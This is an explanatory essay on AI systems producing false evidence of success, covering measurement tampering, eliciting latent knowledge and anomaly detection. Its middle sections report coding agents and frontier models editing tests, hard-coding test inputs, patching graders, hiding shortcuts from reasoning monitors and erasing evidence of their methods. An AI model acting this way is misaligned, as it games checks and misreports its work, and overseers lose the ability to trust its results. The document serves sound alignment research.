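# Telling real success from faked evidence of success in AI systems: latent knowledge and mechanistic anomaly detection

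## Achieving an outcome and producing evidence of it

People usually judge an AI system by evidence such as test results, camera footage, a written report, or the opinion of someone who has looked at the output. A system can produce this evidence by achieving the outcome it is supposed to indicate, or it can produce the evidence without the outcome, which researchers call measurement tampering. Two lines of research address this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get a model to report honestly what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags inputs on which a model produces a familiar output by an unfamiliar internal process.

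*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, introduced the standard example. A camera watches a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many locks, motors and other devices that no person can operate them well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest. People can follow the simplest sequences step by step, but most are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the footage.

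Suppose the search turns up three plans. The first traps the thief at the door, and the diamond stays where it is. The second lets the thief take the diamond and puts a convincing fake in its place. The third also lets the thief take the diamond, but feeds the camera a false image of an undisturbed vault. The footage is the same in all three cases, but its cause differs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how the picture normally stays constant because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, whereas after a swap it stays constant because someone noted how the diamond looked and built a matching replica.

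Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the situation in general terms. Slightly simplified, the world is in some state *s*, which has a real value *V*(*s*) to the people concerned. The state produces an observation *o* = *O*(*s*). The judge, who has only *o*, holds a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about which state lies behind it, and gives the observation its expected value under that belief:

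score(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) · *V*(*s*), summed over all states *s*.

The score depends on the true state only through *o*, so if *O*(*s*₁) = *O*(*s*₂), then *s*₁ and *s*₂ get the same score, however much they differ in value. A judge who is 99% sure that a picture of a diamond means there is a diamond gives all three plans 99% of full marks.

Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that has to install two packages, with a human evaluator who reads only the log. For the second package, the assistant can skip the installation, try it in the ordinary way (a failure then leaves an error message), or try it with a command that discards error messages. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log about that package assigns some probability *p* to the assistant having hidden a failure, and the remaining probability to it never having tried. When *p* is low enough, an assistant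 trained on the evaluator's preferences does best by hiding errors. In simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to ordinary installation at the value of *p* that the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues add that an evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would score that policy correctly on average without observing anything, but they call this solution unrealistic.

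### What a search for high scores selects

A search over plans keeps whatever scores well. A plan can score well because it is good or because its score is wrong, so the search selects for scoring errors as well as for good plans. By contrast, a kitchen scale that is off by a few random grams does little harm, because nothing selects the weighings it gets wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 plan in 1,000 protects the diamond and 1 in 10,000 fakes the camera picture. Among 10,000 plans, 10 protect the diamond and 1 fakes the picture, so 1 in 11 of the plans that appear to succeed is a fake. If thieves improve until only 1 plan in 100,000 protects the diamond, then among 100,000 plans, 1 protects it and 10 fake the picture, so 10 in 11 of the plans that appear to succeed are fakes. The share of fakes rises because protecting the diamond has become harder, even though the camera is no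 worse and faking the picture is no easier.

These shares assume a search that accepts any plan that looks good. A search for the highest expected score can do worse. If trapping the thief succeeds 95 times in 100 and the false image is convincing 999 times in 1,000 (again invented figures), the search picks the false image every time.

Most of the mathematics on this goes under the name of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measured score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* the error, and ask how well *M* tracks *G* among the top scores. If goal and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the correlation at the top falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and selecting hard does little damage. If the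 error has a heavy tail, huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. When that tail is heavier than the goal's, the correlation at the top can turn negative, and pushing the score further then harms the goal. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal supports choosing roughly the top half of the candidates (49%), and one that correlates 0.99 supports choosing the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

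That analysis mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal, but in tampering the two are linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal still rises with the score. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go together with low values of the goal. In that case, a very high score is much more likely to come from the error than from the goal, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Tampering involves the same kind of dependence, because the score contains hardly any error when the diamond is guarded and consists entirely of error when it has been stolen. The theorem does not carry over directly, though, because a picture can only look so good, so the error in the vault has no heavy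 tail. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wide range of simulated environments and often found a critical point beyond which more optimisation of an imperfect score lowered true performance.

### More sensors and more careful judges

Installing more cameras and examining the footage more closely helps. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that failed tampering tends to leave traces when there are several measurements. If the system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage conflicts, and if it hacks both clumsily, the footage looks fake. Redundancy therefore makes successful fakes rarer. In the invented example, suppose that extra sensors cut the faking plans from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Even with the better thieves, the share of fakes among good-looking plans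 then drops from 10 in 11 back to 1 in 11. These measures may be enough against a weak planner.

Each new camera adds a condition that a plan has to meet, but a stronger planner can predict every camera's footage and the judge's reaction to it, and search for plans that meet all the conditions at once. Although fakes that work on every camera are rarer than fakes that work on one, a longer search can find them. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but do not rely on them, partly because the method may break down for sophisticated systems and partly because they think it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They treat a human inspector as one more sensor, which can also be defeated. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

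In control engineering, *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* proves a formal version of the limit for linear systems, in which readings and future states are weighted sums of present quantities. Nobody can accurately reconstruct the state of such a system once an attacker controls more than half the sensors. Roughly, the attacker can make the corrupted majority report the same false state, so that the remaining sensors look faulty. This bound may not be final, since *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can go beyond it under suitable conditions. But counting corrupted sensors doesn't help detect the fake diamond, because after a swap every camera still works and correctly registers an object that looks like a diamond. An instrument that responds differently to the real stone and the fake, such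 as a hardness test, would help, but the planner would then have one more property to copy.

Roger and colleagues also note some more mundane limits. Overseers can measure only fairly short-term consequences, the questions have to concern concrete outcomes, and some outcomes are expensive to measure more than once.

### Tampering, error and lying

A score can also be wrong by accident, as when a lens fogs up, a cable fails, or a program passes its tests by luck. Roger and colleagues therefore use the term measurement tampering only when the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. Tampering skews measurements toward a higher score and becomes more effective as the planner improves. A fogged lens, by contrast, is as likely to hide a diamond that is there as to miss a theft, and it fogs no more often when the planner improves. Measurement tampering is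 also narrower than reward hacking, which covers any way of scoring well that the designers did not want, such as exploiting a glitch in a video game.

Tampering with measurements is different from lying in words. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI system in charge of a power plant that hacks the electricity meters instead of generating electricity. It could do this without saying anything false. Lang and colleagues mention the reverse case but set it aside in their analysis. In their example, a system that manages someone's assets falsely tells the owner that they are growing, though the bank's records may still be accurate. Someone who distrusts a statement can check it against other evidence, but tampering corrupts the evidence they would check.

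An AI system can also obstruct evidence without being hostile, so missing footage is weaker evidence of bad faith than false footage. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant which fully shares a person's goals must sometimes choose an action that leaves the person with less information. The choice itself can signal something that only the assistant has observed. An assistant may also withhold details from a person who makes more mistakes when given all of them. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy is less certain but can still form well-calibrated beliefs.

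### What the model has to represent

If the evidence can look the same whether or not the outcome was achieved, an overseer can also look inside the model. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond out of the building. The correct prediction is that the screen will still show the diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which gets this right must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. A system that tampers successfully therefore has information that its overseer lacks, as the companion post to the Redwood Research paper, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, also stresses. An overseer who could extract that information would only need to find out whether the diamond is still there, and would not have to understand the plan or outwit the planner.

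Whether the argument applies depends on how the model makes its predictions. Roger and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a program will pass its tests. The model might just check the lines of code that each test runs, without working out whether the program is correct, in which case there is no hidden answer about correctness to extract.

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples means repeatedly giving the network inputs for which the right output is available, measuring the error in its own output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Nobody writes the resulting procedure. Training favours whatever fits the examples, and quite different procedures can fit them equally well.

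While the network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. If it represents the theft at all, it does so in these numbers, which have no labels. To interpret them, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from the activations and is often just a weighted sum. They collect activations from cases where they know whether the diamond stayed, and train the probe to tell those cases apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

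The usual metric for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two real diamonds scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fakes 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four possible pairs of a real diamond and a fake correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a score threshold for flagging fakes. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common fakes are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still accept many fakes as real when most good-looking plans are fakes.

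A network or probe may also behave differently in use than it did in training, because it meets inputs that differ from its training examples. This shift is unavoidable in the vault, because reliable labels exist only for cases that people understand, especially the trusted set, the examples on which overseers are confident that appearance and reality agree. A probe trained on these examples may have learned to detect whether the diamond is there, but it may just as easily have learned to detect whether the footage looks as if it is. These two kinds of probe give different answers only when someone has faked the footage well.

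## Current models that pass the check without doing the task

The best-measured examples of AI systems faking evidence of success come from programming. A coding agent is a language model (a network trained to continue text) that can also open and edit files and run commands. A user asks it to change a program, and the usual evidence that the change works is a set of unit tests, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. An agent can pass the tests by writing a correct program, but it can also pass by rewriting the tests, or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the right results only for those. Both shortcuts are measurement tampering, though researchers who study agents usually use the broader terms reward hacking or specification gaming.

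### Tests that no honest program can pass

On ordinary programming tasks, a pass looks the same whether or not the program is correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithm puzzles. A language model then alters the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one version, a single value changes, so a function that should return 2 passes only if it returns 3. In the other version, the tests contradict each other by requiring the same call to return two different results.

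The agents could read and edit the test files, but were instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the written task. An agent that followed these instructions would always fail, so every pass means the agent cheated. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model and the best at programming in the experiment, passed 76% of the altered software tasks when the tests had one wrong value and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles whose tests had one wrong value.

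Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs, or had the program count its calls so that it could return different results for two identical calls. In one task, the altered test required a single value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in a new type of object that counts as equal to any string. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

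Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under looser instructions, and on 1% under strict ones. One of the loose versions told agents to pass all the tests, so a high rate there partly reflects contradictory orders. On the software tasks, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and call in a person lowered it further, to 9%, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

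These figures measure how often an agent cheats when it has no honest way to pass, so they overstate the rate in everyday work. But Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for cheating in successful attempts at the original, solvable tasks. The researchers read some of the flagged attempts themselves and found that most were real cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

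### Frontier models and their own developers' tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found the same behaviour in tasks it had not designed to be impossible. In one, the agent must speed up a training script while leaving the resulting network weights essentially unchanged. The scoring program times the script and compares the new weights with a reference copy. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that an agent can copy the reference weights and skip the training. METR reported that almost every run on this task involved hacking. Zhong and colleagues mention that in METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 also replaced the function that the scoring program used to tell the time.

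METR found such cases partly by automatically searching the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. This reasoning often contained evidence of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the models were aware that users did not want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, an independent set of tests, also found that o3 was the most prone to cheating of five models, and that it often cheated after explicit instructions not to.

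The best-known example is a chess experiment by the group Palisade Research, which told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. This experiment is weaker evidence because the models were told only to win, so a model could have thought that editing the file was allowed.

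In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to complete the task "or appear to do so". At least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings. This rate is more useful than the rates on impossible tasks because it measures how much cheating an overseer would find among results that look like successes.

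In one incident, someone told an internal OpenAI model to use a particular piece of software. The model got its answer another way and, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, inserted code that erased the evidence of its method.

METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios, so the finding concerns how agents get through the task at hand. The companies also had considerable influence over what became public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that they could withdraw without an announcement and redact private information, and that METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not need.

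### Training that rewards looking right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how standard training can produce this behaviour when the judges are people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training shifts the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The researchers compared small language models before and after this training on two kinds of task whose right answers they could establish independently.

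In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

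For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model on predicted human ratings, using either ratings collected for that task or general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same for programming. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

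Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became much worse at catching mistakes. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved the wrong output this often:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
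| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the evaluators' tests weren't used in training.

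For comparison, Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on correctness itself. Its answers improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less, so the problem came mainly from the gap between the reward and the right answer. However, the models were small by current standards, and evaluators had only a few minutes to judge an argument about a long text. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

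Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. After this training, all four models gamed their tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase reflects greater skill, because some of the models could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat at it before the training.

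Five of the eight tasks in this study involve no programming. In one, a model plays a salesperson who has too few valid sales to meet a quota but can meet it by recording invalid ones. In another, a customer service model must send every customer a link to rate the conversation. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry. Leaving out the link for angry customers raises the average rating without falsifying any ratings, because those customers can't submit one.

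Another coding task asked the model to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, which checked only that each answer was present and correctly formatted, and then made up a summary of the missing article. Yet the two Claude models in the study gamed their tasks least overall, and xAI's Grok 4 gamed them most. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite experiments, including those in a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding such hacks led models to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotaging code and oversight.

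### When the written reasoning becomes part of the score

METR caught much of the cheating because models wrote about it in their reasoning. An accident at Google shows how training can weaken that source of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

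Over the run, words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

A model that loses points when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the mention. If the shortcut still earns points on the task, leaving out the mention lets the model earn those points and avoid the penalty. Training reinforces whatever happens to score well, so a model can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone.

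A rough calculation shows how misleading the text had become. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking means it took 126 by the end, then it mentioned about 89 of them at first and about 80 later, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Hacking would have grown by a quarter, but an overseer who counted admissions would have concluded that it had fallen by a tenth, and one who searched for suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

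An admission in the reasoning therefore remains good evidence of a shortcut, but the absence of one is weak evidence of honest work, and weaker still after any training that penalised admissions. The accident is also a reason to rely less on developers' assurances. METR's 2026 assessment relied partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but a company could truthfully say this and still have done something similar by accident.

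Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. In other experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice. METR also found in 2026 that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. So an overseer can learn a lot from a model's reasoning as long as the model needs it to do the work and nobody, deliberately or otherwise, grades the reasoning for looking innocent.

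### Are these just bugs in the graders?

Many programmers would call most of these cases ordinary bugs. Someone left the test files editable, stored the reference weights where an agent could copy them, or gave evaluators three minutes for a job that takes thirty. On this view, fixing the grader is enough, without a theory of what models know. Some evidence supports this. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Wen and colleagues removed most of the problem by rewarding correct answers.

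The objection is right about each individual loophole, but it doesn't explain why models exploit so many different ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested frontier models on tasks ranging from sales records to multiple-choice questions, and every model gamed a majority of the settings at least some of the time. A bug in a grader only matters if a model exploits it, and their before-and-after comparison indicates that training on checkable problems makes models more likely to do so, even in settings unlike the training tasks. Explicit instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so vague instructions are not the only cause.

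Repairs also tend to close one route at a time. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped a great deal with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write special cases for the tests or use the object that equals everything. Hiding the tests closed nearly all the routes but worsened results on honest tasks, because agents also use tests to find their own mistakes. Whoever repairs a grader has to think of a route before the model finds it, or notice afterwards that a good score was false.

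### Cheats that a better check exposes

Published rates of cheating cover only the cheats that researchers had a way to detect, so they don't measure how many escape every check. Zhong and colleagues could count cheats because they had planted the contradictions themselves. Wen and colleagues had the full set of tests for each program and, for each question, the verdict of several readers who had no time limit. In the summary task, the experimenters had left the file empty.

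A better check is often available but too expensive to use on everything. Wen and colleagues note that verdicts from experts with unlimited time cost too much for large-scale training, so developers train on quicker ratings. Human review of code has the same problem. When METR ran an agent on a small number of real software tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. This gap can arise without any cheating, because tests cover only part of what a program's maintainers want from it.

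Using another language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but less reliable on complex work. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on puzzles. On the software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated names for its database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent complied, saying that this preserved compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the agent made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. A person who compared the change with the original request could still have seen that it did the opposite.

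For some work, no such comparison is available. No set of tests can show whether a research strategy is sound, and the results may take years to arrive. METR's assessment found agents much weaker on tasks without an easy way to measure progress. According to URIBurner's summary, on these tasks they made critical errors, talked themselves into doing easier versions of the task and overstated what they had accomplished. METR's reviewers could recognise these failures because they still understood the work better than the agents did. An overseer without that advantage, like the people guarding the diamond in the vault, would have only the report and whatever the agent chose to leave in the files.

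## The diamond in the vault: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The people guarding the diamond have nothing more reliable to check the footage against, but the AI system that operates the vault has already predicted what its plan will do. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train such a system to answer questions about the plan's effects honestly. They don't have a solution, but for each training method they consider, they describe a situation in which the system could still give false answers.

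### The predictor, the planner and the reporter

The predictor is a neural network trained on past camera footage. It takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The planner searches for the action sequence whose forecast gets the highest score from a model trained to imitate human ratings.

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra output on the predictor's network that answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter can use the activations that encode what the predictor has inferred about the situation. If the reporter answered honestly, the planner could reject every plan for which the answer is no. The reporter also has to be cheap to train and run, or developers would be tempted to use the system without it.

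Christiano and colleagues require the reporter to answer correctly only where the truth would be obvious to anyone who understood what had happened. If someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, a reporter that says the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly wrong. If someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time, people can disagree about whether it is still the same chair. The reporter doesn't have to settle that, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened.

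The natural way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People label each case, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already worked out what happens, and putting that into words may be the simplest way to answer.

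### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of their values. Inference means using the net to work out the probabilities of the other variables once some are known.

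A small net for the vault could have four variables:

action sequence → diamond in vault → picture ← camera tampering ← action sequence

The action sequence affects both whether the diamond stays in the vault and whether anyone tampers with the camera, and these two variables determine the picture. Suppose a person sees nothing special in a complicated action sequence. With invented numbers, the person thinks the diamond has a 90% chance of staying and the camera has an independent 1% chance of being tampered with. The picture shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if tampering has faked the picture, which has a probability of 1 − 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.901. After seeing a diamond in the picture, the person therefore believes that it is in the vault with probability 0.90 / 0.901, or about 99.9%.

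The predictor's net contains more knowledge about the same action sequence, including that it corrupts the camera and lets the thief escape with the diamond. The predictor therefore correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond. A reporter could use this net in two ways. The direct translator looks up the predictor's variable for the diamond and answers that it is gone. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast picture, repeats the person's calculation, and answers that the diamond is almost certainly there.

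Both reporters give the same answers on the training examples. If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, the predictor represents a theft and a person would conclude the same. If a trapdoor stops the thief, both reporters answer that the diamond is safe. When the weak AI tampers with the camera, it does so too clumsily to fool anyone. Because the examples include only cases that people understand, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score doesn't determine which of them training will produce.

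Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose 5 of 10,000 labels are wrong because the labellers missed a fake. The direct translator is penalised on those 5 examples for giving the right answer, while the human simulator makes the same mistakes as the labellers and isn't penalised. Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another one is clearly better, an AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck the few examples with an unusually large effect on the reporter. But even perfect labels leave the two reporters tied, so Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside. The next section explains an impossibility theorem from 2026 that also concerns what correct feedback can't guarantee.

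### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which the method might fail, including how the predictor reasons and how people label the data. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent, or that training would favour the honest reporter. If this reply fails, the builder has to find a new method.

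A counterexample counts only if the reporter's answer is clearly false and the system has the information to do better. The question must be about something concrete, in words the system can understand, and the system must predict the effects of the event that its reporter denies. One case that meets all these conditions is a system that predicts a picture of a diamond because it is about to install a convincing fake, while its reporter answers that the real diamond is still there.

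The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect a predictor to be a Bayes net. But they argue that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks and fail on a Bayes net, where it is clear what an honest reporter should do. Researchers can also test many methods on paper against this simple case in the time one experiment would take.

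### Better evidence for the people who label

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the examples. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

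However, training could also produce a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, someone who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would agree with the operator whenever the predictor recognised the trick, so it would do as well as the direct translator. The planner might later find an attack that depends on a transistor property no human knows about. The ideal observer would miss it, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

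AI assistants could teach people about such attacks, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and explain things well. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, the predictor would contain knowledge that people could not acquire with the same amount of computation, even with help. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people possible with that much computation would then pass training and could still miss an attack that relies on this extra knowledge.

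Labellers could also use cameras or microphones whose readings the predictor never has to forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the system may infer that these sensors exist. A reporter could then predict all the readings and give the answer a person would draw from them, which need not be much harder than imitating a person who sees one camera. Asking what an imaginary sensor would show may not help either, because the predictor has learned only from sensors that existed, and its forecast for one it represents as nonexistent may be meaningless.

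Another AI could design an experiment to expose the tampering. But an experiment can also tamper with the vault, so alarming results don't prove that anything was wrong beforehand. One response is to be suspicious only if a short experiment produces the alarming result, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample. Suppose that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10, so the test works. But 3,100 steps of tampering take 300 steps to undo, which is longer than a simple attempt from scratch, so the most thorough tampering would look the least suspicious.

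Another idea is to look for plans that resemble obvious tampering. If a system can show a false picture of a diamond, a small change to its plan should make it show something absurd. This fails if the system first installs a device that cuts the system's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan then stops the system before it tampers, so no similar plan reveals the tampering.

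### When the AI's concepts differ from ours

The most ambitious proposal for better labels would give people the predictor's knowledge directly. It would search for the changes to the human Bayes net that most improve predictions of the footage, and people would then label examples using the improved net. But the best net for prediction might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people using it could forecast every frame without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

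A model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the problem of working out how an AI's ontology corresponds to a human one. In their simplest example, a predictor has a variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, which stores what is at that position. A person instead has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which of those values includes that position.

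This translation is easy because the predictor still stores the word "diamond", or something equivalent. If it stored only data about atoms, the translator would need a way to recognise the arrangements of atoms that make up a diamond, a robber and a pack. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that differ from people in less tidy ways. Inside large language models, researchers find some structures they recognise and many they don't. These models may mostly use human concepts in a form that nobody has yet identified, or some of their computation may have no short description in human terms.

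Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some patterns of cells move across the grid like objects. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and reason about objects. To answer questions about objects, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so it has to store twice as much if the patterns become twice as large. The human simulator stores only how people expect objects to behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a reporter that answers honestly has to be more complicated than one that imitates human answers.

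Differences in concepts may be only part of the problem. A predictor might train a smaller model of its own while it works, or search through plans internally, and either would create more places where knowledge could be hidden. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lay in ontology identification, and mentioned both 50% and 5% as possibilities.

### Penalties that might favour honesty

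In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a contest in early 2022, the organisers say they suspect that better data alone cannot solve the problem. The alternative is to take into account how the reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises a sum:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the one with the lower penalty wins. The task is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

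Penalising complexity could favour an honest reporter, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only has to identify certain concepts in the predictor. In the Game of Life example, however, the translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes more detailed, while the human model stays the same size. The penalty could then favour the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question doesn't avoid this, because even one concept can be very hard to translate.

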